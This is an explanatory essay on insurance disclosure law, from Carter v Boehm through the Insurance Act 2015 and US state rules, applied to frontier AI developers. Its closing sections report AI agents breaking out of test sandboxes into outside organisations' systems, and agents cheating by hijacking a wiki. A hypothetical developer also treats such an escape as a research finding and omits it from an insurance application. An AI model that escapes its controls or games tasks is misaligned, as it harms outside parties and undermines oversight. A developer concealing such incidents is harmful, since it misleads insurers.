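# Can insurance law make AI developers disclose honestly? Utmost good faith, misrepresentation and the voiding of policies

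## What must a company tell its insurer?

In an insurance contract, one party charges a price to take on the financial consequences of another party's risk. The buyer nearly always knows that risk better than the insurer, which sets its price largely on what the buyer reports. A shipowner knows the state of the hull, for example, and a manufacturer knows how often its products have failed. Courts addressed this imbalance with the principle of utmost good faith (*uberrima fides*), which requires the parties to an insurance contract to be more candid with each other than parties to an ordinary contract. A business must describe its risk truthfully, and in some legal systems it must also volunteer facts that nobody asked about. If it fails to do so, the insurer can sometimes treat the policy as if it had never existed and pay nothing.

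The imbalance is especially large in artificial intelligence. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, runs tests that no outsider sees in full, and it is often the first to learn that a model has misbehaved. Regulators, customers and the public depend heavily on what it chooses to publish. When the developer buys insurance, it has to describe itself to an insurer with money at stake, and if the description is false, it could lose its cover just when it faces a large claim. That risk might lead developers to report their models' capabilities and incidents truthfully, but how strong the incentive is depends on the details of insurance law.

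Davey (2025), in *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*, calls the insurance duty an inversion of the rule in almost every other market, where each side may keep valuable information to itself. The usual defence of the duty is that an insurer who is given the key facts need not investigate every risk itself and can quote quickly. Davey suspects that this partly reverses cause and effect. Insurers may be able to quote quickly because the law makes buyers disclose, and other markets in contracts that depend on chance have developed without such a law. Still, the usual defence is stronger for an AI model than for a warehouse, because a surveyor can inspect a warehouse in an afternoon, while an outsider would need the developer's help to repeat its internal tests.

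### The people and the documents

The company that buys insurance is the policyholder, which older texts call "the insured" or "the assured". It usually works through a broker, who gathers information about the risk and takes it to insurers. The underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure the risk, at what price and on what terms. The name comes from signing the policy. Hildyard explained in an 1847 treatise that only the insurer signs a policy, whereas both parties sign most contracts.

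The company fills in an application form with questions about things like revenue, past losses and security practices. For a large or unusual risk, the broker also sends a file of documents and may arrange a meeting. If the underwriter accepts the risk, the company pays the premium, which is the price of the cover. The policy sets out what the insurer covers and the limit, which is the most it will pay. If something goes wrong, the company makes a claim, which is a request for payment. This may be the first time anyone at the insurer checks the application closely.

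Liability insurance covers damages that the policyholder owes to other people, and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. Suppose an AI developer pays $1 million for liability cover with a limit of $50 million, and a court then orders it to pay a hospital $20 million for harm that its model caused. The insurer pays the $20 million unless it has voided the policy, in which case the developer must pay. Directors' and officers' insurance covers the people who run a company, and often the company too, when investors or others sue over how they ran it. Such a lawsuit might concern a misleading public statement about a model's safety.

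### Carter v Boehm

English lawyers trace the duty of disclosure to a dispute over a pepper-trading post. In 1766 the Court of King's Bench, in *Carter v Boehm*, had to decide whether an underwriter could refuse to pay for the loss of Fort Marlborough, an East India Company settlement on the west coast of Sumatra. Its governor, Carter, traded on his own account and had about £20,000 of goods there. He insured half that sum against a foreign enemy's taking the fort between October 1759 and October 1760. His brother in London arranged the policy through a broker, and Charles Boehm signed it on 9 May 1760 for a premium of £400, or 4%. (The law report has George Carter as governor and Roger as the brother; the historian Robin Pearson, in an article also called *Carter v Boehm*, has them the other way round.)

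By then the fort had fallen. Two French warships arrived on 1 April 1760, and the French took control two days later. The voyage to London took six to eight months, so neither Boehm nor the brother could have heard about it.

The central question in the dispute was what the governor had known the previous autumn. Britain and France were at war, and French ships had been taking British ones in the region since 1757. Pearson recounts that in August 1759 Carter received a letter from Alexander Wynch, a Company agent who had talked with some of the French at the Cape of Good Hope. They had considered attacking Fort Marlborough late in 1758 but had given up the idea. Carter's council had discounted an earlier, third-hand report that nine French ships were on their way, but in response to Wynch's letter it ordered a plan of defence and a report on the fortifications. On 16 September Carter and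 a colleague wrote to the Company that the fort could not withstand the French, and that trying to hold it would end in the "absolute loss of everything". Six days later Carter wrote to his brother that he was "now more afraid than formerly" of a French attack, mentioned that the French seemed to have intended one the year before, and asked for the insurance. Both letters left on the same ship, and Boehm saw neither before he signed.

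Boehm refused to pay. His counsel argued that an insurer has a right to know as much as the insured knows, and that Carter had concealed both the weakness of the fort and the likelihood of an attack. The broker admitted under cross-examination that he did not believe Boehm would have written the policy after reading the letters. A special jury of merchants still found for Carter, and Boehm asked for a new trial.

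Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, began with the buyer's duty to disclose the facts on which the odds depend. He said, in the judgment reprinted in *The History of Insurance*, that these facts "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only" and that the underwriter trusts the buyer not to withhold any. If the buyer leaves one out, even by honest mistake, the policy is void because the insurer is running a different risk from the one it agreed to run. Mansfield held insurers to the same standard, so an underwriter who insured a voyage while privately knowing that the ship had arrived would have to return the premium.

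He then set limits. Either party could be "innocently silent" about matters open to both, and a buyer need not mention what the underwriter knew, ought to have known, or had chosen not to hear about. *French attack heralds hallmark of British law* (Tilley, 2016) quotes at length from the passages that apply those limits to Boehm. People acquainted with Indian affairs knew the condition of the fort, and its weakness mattered less than it might seem, because the jury took the policy to cover the risk that a European force would attack, not the risk that the fort would fail to resist. The chance of an attack depended on the naval forces in those seas. An underwriter in London in May 1760 could judge that better than a governor writing from Sumatra eight months earlier, and Boehm, a director of the Bank of England, had plenty of people to ask. Boehm also knew that the insurance was for the governor,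 who must have known the state of the place, could not reveal it without breaching his duty to the Company, and evidently feared something. Boehm knew all this and, in the words of *Carter v Boehm*, "signed this policy, without asking a question".

So the governor won, even though lawyers cite the case for how strict a buyer's duty to disclose is. Mansfield refused a new trial and warned that insurers could abuse the rule too. He considered it fraud for an underwriter to notice that information was missing, take the premium anyway and object only after a loss.

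The French plan of 1758 is the awkward part of the judgment. Carter had learned of it from a private letter from Wynch, and it had alarmed him enough to act. Mansfield held that an abandoned plan did not bear on the risk in the year of the policy. He treated Carter's fears as speculation and the broker's evidence as opinion after the event. Pearson allows that Mansfield may have given the information in the letter too little weight. For an AI developer, the equivalent of Wynch's letter would be a report of a near miss, such as a model almost shutting down a customer's systems last year because of a fault that engineers have since repaired.

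### The 1906 Act

Parliament put the judges' rules into four sections of a statute, the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, Britain's official law-reform bodies, have noted that courts applied most of the Act's principles to other kinds of insurance.

Section 17 made marine insurance a contract of utmost good faith, and let either party avoid the contract if the other failed to observe that good faith. Avoiding a policy, or voiding it, means cancelling it from its start, which Americans call rescission. Section 18 required the buyer to disclose, before the contract was concluded, every material circumstance that it knew or ought to have known in the ordinary course of business. A circumstance was material if it "would influence the judgment of a prudent insurer" in setting the premium or deciding whether to accept the risk. This test made no allowance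 for a buyer who honestly thought a fact unimportant, which is one reason the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission warned that the duty "can operate as a trap". "Circumstance" also included any communication the buyer had received, so Wynch's letter would have counted as one, as would an email from an outside tester to an AI company.

Mansfield's limits survived as exceptions. Unless the insurer asked, the buyer could leave out facts that reduced the risk, facts the insurer knew or should have known, and facts whose disclosure it had waived. But the insurer had no matching duty to ask questions, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Disclosure and misrepresentation* describes the result as an imbalance between the parties. Section 19 separately required the broker to disclose material facts, even if the client did not know them.

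Section 20 required every material statement the buyer made during the negotiations to be true. A statement of fact had to be substantially correct, while a statement of expectation or belief only had to be made in good faith. "Our model failed every test of its ability to design a pathogen" would fall under the stricter standard, and "we do not expect this model to be dangerous" under the looser one. All these duties were judged as of the moment the insurer accepted the proposal, whether or not it had yet issued the policy.

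In every case, the insurer could avoid the whole contract. Brooke wrote in *Materiality in Insurance Contracts* that once an insurer had proved the fact was material, the court had no discretion to refuse. Judges later also required inducement, which means that the false statement or omission must have changed what that particular insurer did. Even then, the remedy could be far out of proportion to the mistake. A company might pay £100,000 for £10 million of cover and innocently leave out a fact that would have raised the premium to £110,000. It could then lose the entire £10 million over an underpayment of £10,000.

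One explanation for such severity, according to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, is that the old rules were meant to protect a young insurance industry from exploitation by its customers. Davey adds that the market did not expect insurers to enforce their strict rights every time, so leniency depended largely on the people who settled claims. Such a threat is severe, but it is uncertain whether an insurer will carry it out. For contracts concluded from 12 August 2016, British law has replaced sections 18 to 20 and softened the remedy. American states have their own rules.

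### Four ways to go unpaid

An insurer can refuse to pay a company's claim for reasons other than concealment, and the reasons are easy to confuse.

Misrepresentation is a false statement made to the insurer before the contract is agreed. For example, a developer might write on its application that it has had no security breach in three years, even though intruders copied part of a model last spring.

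Non-disclosure is a failure to volunteer a material fact that the law required the buyer to reveal. For example, nobody asks an AI developer about its internal tests, and it doesn't mention one in which its model helped a tester break into a bank's network.

A policyholder breaches a warranty when something it promised in the policy itself is untrue or stops being true. For example, a developer might promise that an engineer will approve every payment its AI agents make, do this for six months, and then drop the check to save time. This is a breach even if the developer's application was honest. The breach suspends or ends the cover, but the contract remains valid for the earlier months.

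An exclusion is a policy term that leaves some kinds of loss uncovered from the beginning. Suppose a developer answers every question truthfully, and its chatbot later defames a politician. If the policy excludes defamation, the insurer declines the claim, but the policy remains in force for the other losses it covers.

The same fact can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on who asked and what the policy contains. In *Bulkley v. Protection Ins. Co.* (1835), a federal court in Connecticut said that the buyer had no duty to volunteer facts on a matter that a warranty already covered, but that a false answer to the insurer's question about it would still void the policy. The 1906 Act contained a similar exception for facts that a warranty made unnecessary to disclose.

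The rules on misrepresentation and non-disclosure matter most for an AI developer's honesty when it buys insurance, because a developer that breaks them risks losing the whole policy. Exclusions do not create the same pressure. An insurer can refuse to pay for an excluded loss without proving anything about what the developer knew, and a developer whose policy excludes the worst things its models might do has less cover to lose by lying about them.

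## When can an insurer void a business policy?

To void a business policy in England, an insurer must prove that the buyer misstated or left out a material fact, and that this induced the insurer to issue the policy. Since 2016 the insurer has also had to show what it would have done had it known the truth, because that often decides whether it can void the policy or only pay less. American states have their own tests, and several make it easier to void a policy than English law now does.

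### Materiality and inducement

In 1984 the Court of Appeal held that a fact was material if it would have had some impact on a prudent underwriter's thinking. The insurer did not have to show that its own underwriter would have thought differently. In 1994 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reconsidered that rule in *Pan Atlantic v Pine Top* (usually cited by its 1995 law report).

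Pan Atlantic insured American liability risks and bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from Pine Top. When Pan Atlantic's broker presented the business for renewal in 1982, he gave the 1981 losses as $235,768, when they were really $468,168. He also left out a $25,000 claim from 1980. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Pan Atlantic Insurance Co Ltd v Pine Top Insurance Co*, Pan Atlantic admitted that it had failed to disclose these items, and nobody suggested the failure was deliberate.

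The judges all assessed materiality by reference to a prudent underwriter, but they split three to two over how much influence a fact must have. *The English law of non-disclosure revised* (Fancourt and Gouge, 1994) describes both positions. Lord Mustill, for the majority, noted that the 1906 Act required only that a fact would "influence" the underwriter's judgment, when Parliament could easily have written "decisively influence". He also thought a stricter test would be unworkable for buyers, because a company with six pieces of bad news might decide that no single one would have changed the underwriter's mind and disclose none of them. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, would have counted a fact as material only if a prudent insurer would have refused the risk or charged more because of it. He thought underwriters were at least as likely to disagree about what they wanted to know as about what they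 would have done, and that the looser test could do great injustice to a buyer who left something out by accident. Fancourt and Gouge found the two readings of the statute's wording fairly evenly balanced.

The majority's test obliges buyers to disclose a great deal, but the Lords combined it with a new requirement of inducement. An insurer that would have taken the risk on the same terms anyway can no longer void the policy by pointing to what a more careful competitor would have done. Pine Top still won, because the House of Lords dismissed Pan Atlantic's appeal, though on grounds that *Insurers—Influenced But Yet Not Induced* called "quite different" from those in the court below. The remedy remained cancelling the whole policy. Sir Donald Nicholls had complained in the Court of Appeal that fairness called for adjusting the premium or the cover when an omission was inadvertent, and that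 English law did not allow this.

Later cases have made inducement harder to prove. In *Drake v Provident* (2003), a motorist had not disclosed a driving conviction. Together with an earlier accident on his record, the conviction would have raised his premium. But the insurer had wrongly recorded the accident as his fault, and if it had quoted him the higher price, he would have corrected the record and paid the normal rate. One of the appeal judges, Lord Justice Rix, thought the court should consider everything the two sides would have said to each other if the motorist had disclosed the conviction. As Davey explains, later judges have adopted this approach, so an insurer has to take into account the reassuring facts a buyer would have supplied along with the worrying one.

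In *Niramax v Zurich* (2021), the Court of Appeal held that an insurer can void a policy for non-disclosure only if the omission was an effective cause of the policy's terms, not just one link in a chain of events. A waste company had failed to disclose that a previous insurer had imposed special terms on it, but Zurich's pricing method did not take such terms into account. A junior underwriter had also put the business in the wrong category and charged too little. Zurich argued that disclosure would have sent the file to a senior colleague, who would have noticed the mistake, but the court held that this was not enough. An insurer that prices AI risks by revenue and industry alone could have the same difficulty if it tried to void a policy over an undisclosed safety test.

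### What counts as a fair presentation

For business buyers, the *Insurance Act 2015* replaced the separate duties of the 1906 Act with a single duty of fair presentation. Before the contract begins, the buyer must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. If it doesn't, it can still comply by giving enough information to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions. The 1906 standards for statements of fact and of belief still apply. *The Commercial Court's Warning on Fair Presentation of Risk*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, points out that the duty applies again each year because the law treats every renewal as a new contract.

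The disclosure must also be "reasonably clear and accessible" to a prudent insurer. Davey traces this requirement to the Law Commissions' concern that companies might overwhelm underwriters with undigested data. Under the 1906 Act, a buyer could arguably have protected itself by handing over everything it had. An AI developer that gave its insurer a million pages of raw test logs would risk breaching the 2015 Act even if the logs contained the important results.

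The Act keeps the 1906 definition of a material circumstance almost unchanged but adds examples, including unusual facts about the risk and any particular concerns that led the buyer to seek cover. Governor Carter's anxious letter to his brother would fit the second example well.

An accusation can be material even if it has not been proven. In *Berkshire Assets v AXA* (2021), a property company had not disclosed that Malaysian authorities had brought criminal charges against one of its directors over his previous job at a bank. The charges concerned the bank's disclosures to regulators, nobody alleged that he had been personally dishonest, and the authorities later dropped the case. The High Court accepted that facts bearing on a company's competence or care could be material even if they did not suggest dishonesty. Davey considers this too wide, since an insurer with such concerns can ask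 about them. But a cautious buyer has to work with the law as it stands, and Simmons & Simmons' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026) advises that an allegation may be material even if it is unfounded.

No one person in a large company knows everything the company has on record, so the Act specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. The company counts as knowing what its senior management knows, meaning the people who play significant roles in deciding how to manage or organise its activities. It also counts as knowing what the people who arrange its insurance know. These people usually include its outside broker, but confidential information that the broker learned from an unconnected client is excluded. Someone who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids checking it counts as knowing it.

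The company also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search should have revealed. The search covers information held by the company's staff and by others, such as its agents, and may include asking people questions. If a junior engineer knows about a serious fault and no manager does, the company does not automatically know about it. But the company has still breached its duty if the fault is material and a reasonable search should have uncovered it. The New Zealand law firm Duncan Cotterill's *UK Court of Appeal rules on fair presentation* calls the search an important extension of the buyer's duties.

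The Act keeps the old exception for what the insurer knows or should know, and specifies whose knowledge counts. Unless asked, the buyer need not disclose what the underwriters on the deal already know, what a colleague should have told them, or information the insurer holds that the underwriters can readily get. The Act also presumes that an insurer knows what is common knowledge and what any insurer offering that kind of cover in that industry should know. Davey gives the example of *George on High v Alan Boswell* (2023), in which an outsourced claims team had dealt with the correct company four times, although the policy named the wrong one. The High Court treated the underwriters as knowing what the claims team knew, even though there was no system for telling them.

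An insurer can also narrow the policyholder's duty to disclose by the way it words a question. In *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva*, the application form asked whether the business or any partners or directors involved in it had been insolvent. The policyholder did not mention that two of its former corporate partners had become insolvent. The court held that the question naturally referred to current partners and directors, and that by asking it that way Aviva had given up any right to be told about the insolvency of former ones.

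### Delos v Allianz

The leading case on whose knowledge counts concerns a bulk carrier called the *Win Win*. In February 2019 she anchored just outside the port of Singapore, in what turned out to be Indonesian waters. Indonesia was not known to have detained any ship for anchoring there, but that month its navy began arresting ships without warning. According to HFW's *WIN WIN* (2025), she was detained from 17 February 2019 to 9 January 2020. Her war-risks policy, from Allianz and other insurers, treated six months' detention as a total loss and valued her at US$37.5 million.

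The ship's owner, Delos Shipholding, had no other ships and belonged to a group controlled by a Greek family. Its only director was a Greek maritime lawyer. In March 2018, about three months before the insurers agreed the policy, he faced charges in Greece of organised crime and drug trafficking. He denied them, and the authorities later dropped the case. The insurers, who had not known about the charges, argued that Delos had breached its duty of fair presentation and that they owed it nothing.

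The insurers lost in the High Court in 2024 and in the Court of Appeal in July 2025. Both courts held that the director was not part of the company's senior management. He had a contractual duty to follow the family's instructions, signed what they told him to sign, and made no decisions himself. The family members who ran the business did not know that he faced charges. ICLR's *Delos Shipholding SA and others v Allianz Global Corporate and Specialty SE* (2025) summarises the Court of Appeal's reasoning that a director would normally count as senior management, but the judge has to look at what each person actually did.

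The Court of Appeal also rejected the insurers' argument that a reasonable search would have included asking the director about himself. He knew nothing about how the ship traded, so there was little reason to ask him about risks to it, and there was no evidence that other Greek shipping groups routinely asked such directors these questions. The insurers' reliance on an exclusion for detention under customs or quarantine rules and "similar" detentions also failed, because Indonesia had acted to assert control over its waters, which had nothing to do with importing goods or protecting health.

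Simmons & Simmons worry that owners could use a company with a powerless director to keep awkward facts from insurers. Duncan Cotterill think the case is limited to its facts, because directors who make no decisions are common in shipping but unusual elsewhere. The ruling could also work against a company that hides its real decision-makers, because Lord Justice Males, who gave the main judgment, said that someone could play a significant role in running a company without being its employee or holding any formal position. An insurer worried about a particular fact is safest asking about it directly, because a false answer can breach the duty even if the person who gave it did not know the truth.

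Mrs Justice Dias, the High Court judge, found that if the insurers had known about the charges, they would have demanded a new director, the owner would have agreed, and they would have insured the ship anyway. In her view, the silence had therefore changed nothing. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether she was right, but it was sceptical. It thought a court should ask only what terms the insurer would have set, not whether the buyer would have met them. Otherwise a company that hid a problem could later say it would have fixed the problem if told to, and might end up better off than if it had been open from the start.

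### From a smaller payment to no policy

If the insurer proves both a breach and inducement, the remedy depends on the buyer's state of mind and on what the insurer would have done without the breach. *Insurance Act 2015, Schedule 1* (2015) lists the remedies in order of severity.

The harshest remedy is for a deliberate or reckless breach of the duty of fair presentation. The insurer may void the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium. To do so, it must prove that the company knew it was breaching the duty or did not care whether it was. Proving that the company knew the undisclosed fact is not enough, since it may honestly have thought the fact unimportant.

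If a breach was neither deliberate nor reckless, the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done after a fair presentation. If it would not have insured the company on any terms, it may void the policy and reject all claims, even if the company was honest, but it must return the premium.

If the insurer would have agreed to different terms, it can treat the policy as if it contained them. If those terms include an exclusion that applies to the loss, the company gets nothing for that claim but keeps the rest of its cover.

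If the insurer would have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion:

**Percentage of the claim payable = (premium actually charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged) × 100**

In an example from the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000 if the buyer had disclosed properly may cut the claim by a third. Similarly, a company that paid £100,000 instead of £110,000 for £10 million of cover would now receive about £9.09 million on a claim for the full amount. This is far fairer to a careless buyer than the old rule, but it deters carelessness much less.

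The last two remedies can apply together. Suppose a company has a £10 million claim and paid two-thirds of the proper premium, and the insurer would also have made it bear the first £1 million of any loss. Applying that term reduces the claim to £9 million, and the insurer then pays two-thirds of that, which is £6 million.

Lawyers disagree about how to work out what the insurer would have done. Davey would use the terms the two sides would have agreed after a full exchange of information, while Peter MacDonald Eggers, a barrister who represented the owner of the *Win Win*, would use the terms the insurer would have wanted. The choice could change the final payment considerably, because a large company with several insurers competing for its business might well have bargained a proposed 50% premium increase down to 20%.

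A recent case shows that a company can still lose its entire cover without any finding of dishonesty. Cometsambre, a Belgian scrap dealer, had bought liability insurance since 2008 for the ships it chartered. Between May 2020 and October 2021, after 12 years without a fire, it had three fires on ships and two in scrap waiting on the quay. None led to a claim, and Cometsambre did not mention them when it renewed its policy in 2022. That June there was another fire, on the ship *Lowlands Mimosa*, and Cometsambre faced a large claim.

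In July 2026 the High Court held that the insurer, Lloyd's Insurance Company, could void the policy. CMS's *Commercial Court upholds avoidance of insurance policy for failure to disclose pattern* reports that the judge accepted that a prudent underwriter would want to know about every fire on a chartered ship, whether or not anyone had claimed for it. It was only luck that the quayside fires had not broken out on board. Cometsambre argued that its insurer knew scrap metal could burn and should have asked more questions. The court replied that knowing about a hazard in general did not amount to knowing about five fires in 18 months.

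The insurer still had to prove inducement. Judges are wary of underwriters who say after a large loss that they would never have taken the risk, but this underwriter had good evidence. Edwin Coe report that the premium was only about $7,000 to $8,000 a year, while a single cargo inspection cost $3,000 to $4,000. Cometsambre pointed out that the same underwriter had renewed another client's policy after two fires, but that client had disclosed them, a surveyor had found nothing wrong with its cargo, and it paid six times as much. The court believed that the underwriter would have refused to renew Cometsambre's policy at any price, so the insurer could void the policy and return the premium.

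The law firm HFW, which acted for the insurer, called the result a "rare example" of an insurer winning on fair presentation. The case would help an insurer facing an AI developer that had kept quiet about several near misses. In 1766 Lord Mansfield dismissed an abandoned French plan as irrelevant to the following year's risk, but the five fires were much harder to dismiss because they had actually happened.

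Business buyers and insurers can agree to change most of these rules. A term that leaves the buyer worse off generally takes effect only if it is clear and the insurer has done enough to bring it to the buyer's attention. According to Davey, some of the mutual associations that insure shipowners' liabilities routinely exclude the Act, but most of the high-value marine market does not seem to do the same. An insurer and a frontier developer could therefore agree to a policy that restored the old all-or-nothing remedy.

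### The rules in American states

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, where insurance is mainly a matter of state law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, although the parties to a policy may choose another state's law.

California is strict with buyers. Its Insurance Code requires each side to disclose in good faith the material facts that it knows and the other has no means of finding out. If the buyer omits such a fact, even unintentionally, the insurer may rescind the policy. The insurer may also rescind if the buyer made a false statement on a material point, without having to prove intent to deceive. Materiality depends on the probable and reasonable effect of the facts on the insurer in question, not on a hypothetical prudent underwriter. However, neither side has to share its own judgment, even if asked, and courts have excused some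 applicants, mainly in life and health insurance, who honestly did not know a fact or understand its significance.

Under New York's statute, a false statement is material only if the insurer would have refused to make "such contract" had it known the truth. Courts have taken this to mean the same contract at the same price, so an insurer can void the whole policy over a false statement that would only have raised the premium. The insurer can use evidence of how it treated similar applicants, and it need not prove intent to deceive. Unlike in California, a buyer generally has no duty to disclose facts the insurer didn't ask about, though it may not fraudulently conceal them.

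Under the Illinois statute, an insurer can rescind a policy if the company made a false statement with "actual intent to deceive", or if the statement materially affected either the insurer's decision to accept the risk or the hazard it took on. A company can therefore lose its cover over an honest mistake. But the false statement must appear in the policy or the written application, so an insurer cannot rely on something a manager only said in conversation.

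Texas gives honest companies much better protection. The statute requires the falsehood to have been material to the risk or to have contributed to the loss, and the insurer has about three months after discovering the truth to tell the policyholder that it refuses to be bound by the policy. Texas courts also require proof that the applicant intended to deceive the insurer, a requirement the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2023 in a life insurance case, *American National v Arce*. An insurer that could rescind a developer's policy in California over a careless answer might have to pay the same claim in full in Texas.

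Some states also consider whether the falsehood was related to the loss. In Missouri and Kansas, a false statement in a life insurance application matters only if the misrepresented fact contributed to the death, so a smoker who lied about smoking and died in a car crash would still be covered. Those statutes would not apply to an AI developer's liability policy. Wisconsin's law applies more broadly, but an insurer there can also succeed without showing that the misrepresented fact contributed to the loss. English law requires no such link, so an undisclosed security breach could defeat an insurance claim over defamation if the insurer would never have written the policy had it known.

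The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published its *Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance* in 2019. Restatements are not binding, but courts often consult them when their own law is unclear. This Restatement would let an insurer deny a claim or rescind a liability policy over a false statement in the application without proving intent. The insurer would have to show that it would have refused the policy or issued it only on substantially different terms, and that a reasonable insurer in its position would have done the same. The Restatement does not adopt England's proportionate reduction.

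The closest American equivalent of the old English law is in marine insurance. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question apply a federal rule of utmost good faith. Under that rule, a shipowner must volunteer every material fact and can lose its policy for an innocent omission. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and Louisiana, does not treat the rule as settled federal law, so it applies state law. A developer's ordinary liability policy would fall under state law in any case.

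The table compares the rules for business policies, leaving aside any special terms that the parties agree.

| Law | Must the buyer volunteer facts? | Must the insurer show intent? | Is the remedy all or nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, since 2016 | Yes, after a reasonable search | Only to void a policy that it would still have written on other terms | No |
| California | Yes, if it knows them and the insurer cannot find them out | No | Yes |
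| New York | Generally only if asked | No | Yes |
| Illinois | Generally only if asked | No, if the false statement was material | Yes |
| Texas | Generally only if asked | Yes | Yes |
| US federal maritime rule | Yes | No | Yes |

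## What would an AI developer have to disclose?

Much of what a frontier developer must disclose depends on what its insurer asks, and underwriters are still working out what to ask about AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about AI agents, systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. Its contributors include people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse everything in it. The proposed questions include how much the system does without human approval, who manages its risks, and whether that person can explain the system's main safeguards. The list also covers logs of pre-release tests and post-release incidents, and the company's procedure for reporting near misses.

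These questions are better suited to a bank that uses an AI agent than to the company that trained the underlying model. None of them directly covers whether a developer has a stronger model than the ones it sells. Trout and colleagues also want insurance trade bodies to write template application forms, so for now different insurers may ask a developer quite different questions.

They warn that companies often answer questionnaires incorrectly, either by mistake or to mislead. They would rather have outsiders test the system, and would charge less to applicants who give testers deeper access. In *When chatbots go off-script*, Sellers describes how Armilla, an insurer with backing at Lloyd's, already works partly this way. It measures a model's performance before cover begins and pays out if performance later falls below that level.

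Documents other than the application form may also count as part of a developer's application. Some policies define the "application" to include earlier submissions, financial statements and filings with regulators (Skidmore 2024, *5 Issues for Policyholders Pursuing Recovery Litigation To Consider*). Under such a definition, an error in a safety report that a developer filed with a government could become an error in its insurance application.

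### One application under two laws

Larkfield, an imaginary frontier AI developer in California, wants $100 million of liability cover. It sends the same application to one insurer under English law and to another under California law. The form asks about revenue, customers, safety tests on released models, and any "security incident" in the past three years. Larkfield leaves five things out of the application.

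| What Larkfield left out | Fact or belief? | Who knew? | Must it volunteer this? | Could silence void the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test score just under its danger threshold | The score is a fact, but its meaning is partly a belief | Executives | Probably, in both places | Less likely in England than in California |
| An agent that left its test environment | Fact | Executives | Yes, in both places | Yes, in both places |
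| A near miss | Fact | One team | Probably in England; in California, if the team should have reported it | Possibly, in both places |
| A stronger model used only by its own staff | Fact | Executives and many staff | Probably, at least in outline | Possibly, in both places |
| A forecast of next year's capabilities | Belief | Head of research | Sometimes in England; not in California | Unlikely, unless Larkfield told the insurer something different |

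These answers are predictions based on statutes and on cases about things like ships and scrap metal. Each time, the insurer would still have to prove that the missing information mattered to it.

### A score just under the threshold

Frontier developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them. Larkfield's threshold for cyberattacks is solving 100 of 200 hacking tasks. Its newest model solved 94, and Larkfield released it with ordinary safeguards. In the application, Larkfield states that no released model has reached the threshold.

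That statement is true, but it may not be a fair presentation under English law. An underwriter insuring harm caused by the model would probably want to know that it fell only six tasks short. Crossing such a threshold can have serious consequences. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, then an upcoming model, after the model reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks.

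Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also depend on interpretation. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and, according to Fortune (2026), said that the wording of its own safety framework was ambiguous. Larkfield's lawyers could similarly dispute what counts as a "solution", but not that the company had recorded 94 of them.

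If the omission was honest, the English insurer would probably have to keep the policy in force. If it charged $1 million but would have charged $1.25 million had it known the score, it could cut a $100 million claim to $80 million. The Californian insurer could rescind the whole policy if the score was material to its decision. An insurer whose underwriter set the price from revenue alone would have trouble getting either remedy. Skidmore adds that materiality becomes more objective if software priced the policy, because lawyers can examine what data the software used.

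### An agent that left its test environment

In June one of Larkfield's agents got out of a test environment and entered another company's computers. Larkfield's executives found out within days. They regard the episode as a research finding, so they answered "none" to the question about security incidents.

Something similar happened at two real developers in 2026. In July, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It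 found the link to Hugging Face the next day, notified Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July. A full technical report followed on 26 August.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began on 23 July in response to the announcement. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the models with internet access that neither company knew about. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

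The European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it first used them a few weeks after the incidents, to demand information from leading developers about safety, security and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

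Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents that happen during research. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Act's exemption for testing before a product reaches the market probably puts the Hugging Face breach outside its reporting rules. Insurance law has no such exemption, and a liability insurer has an obvious reason to want to know about any test that could make the developer liable. On 29 September a nonprofit law group sued OpenAI in California over the breach, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

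Larkfield therefore takes a serious risk by answering "none", but its reason for doing so is plausible. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* reports that OpenAI had usually treated unexpected model behaviour as a research issue and described it in papers rather than reporting it as a security incident. The company handled the Hugging Face breach differently because it harmed an outsider.

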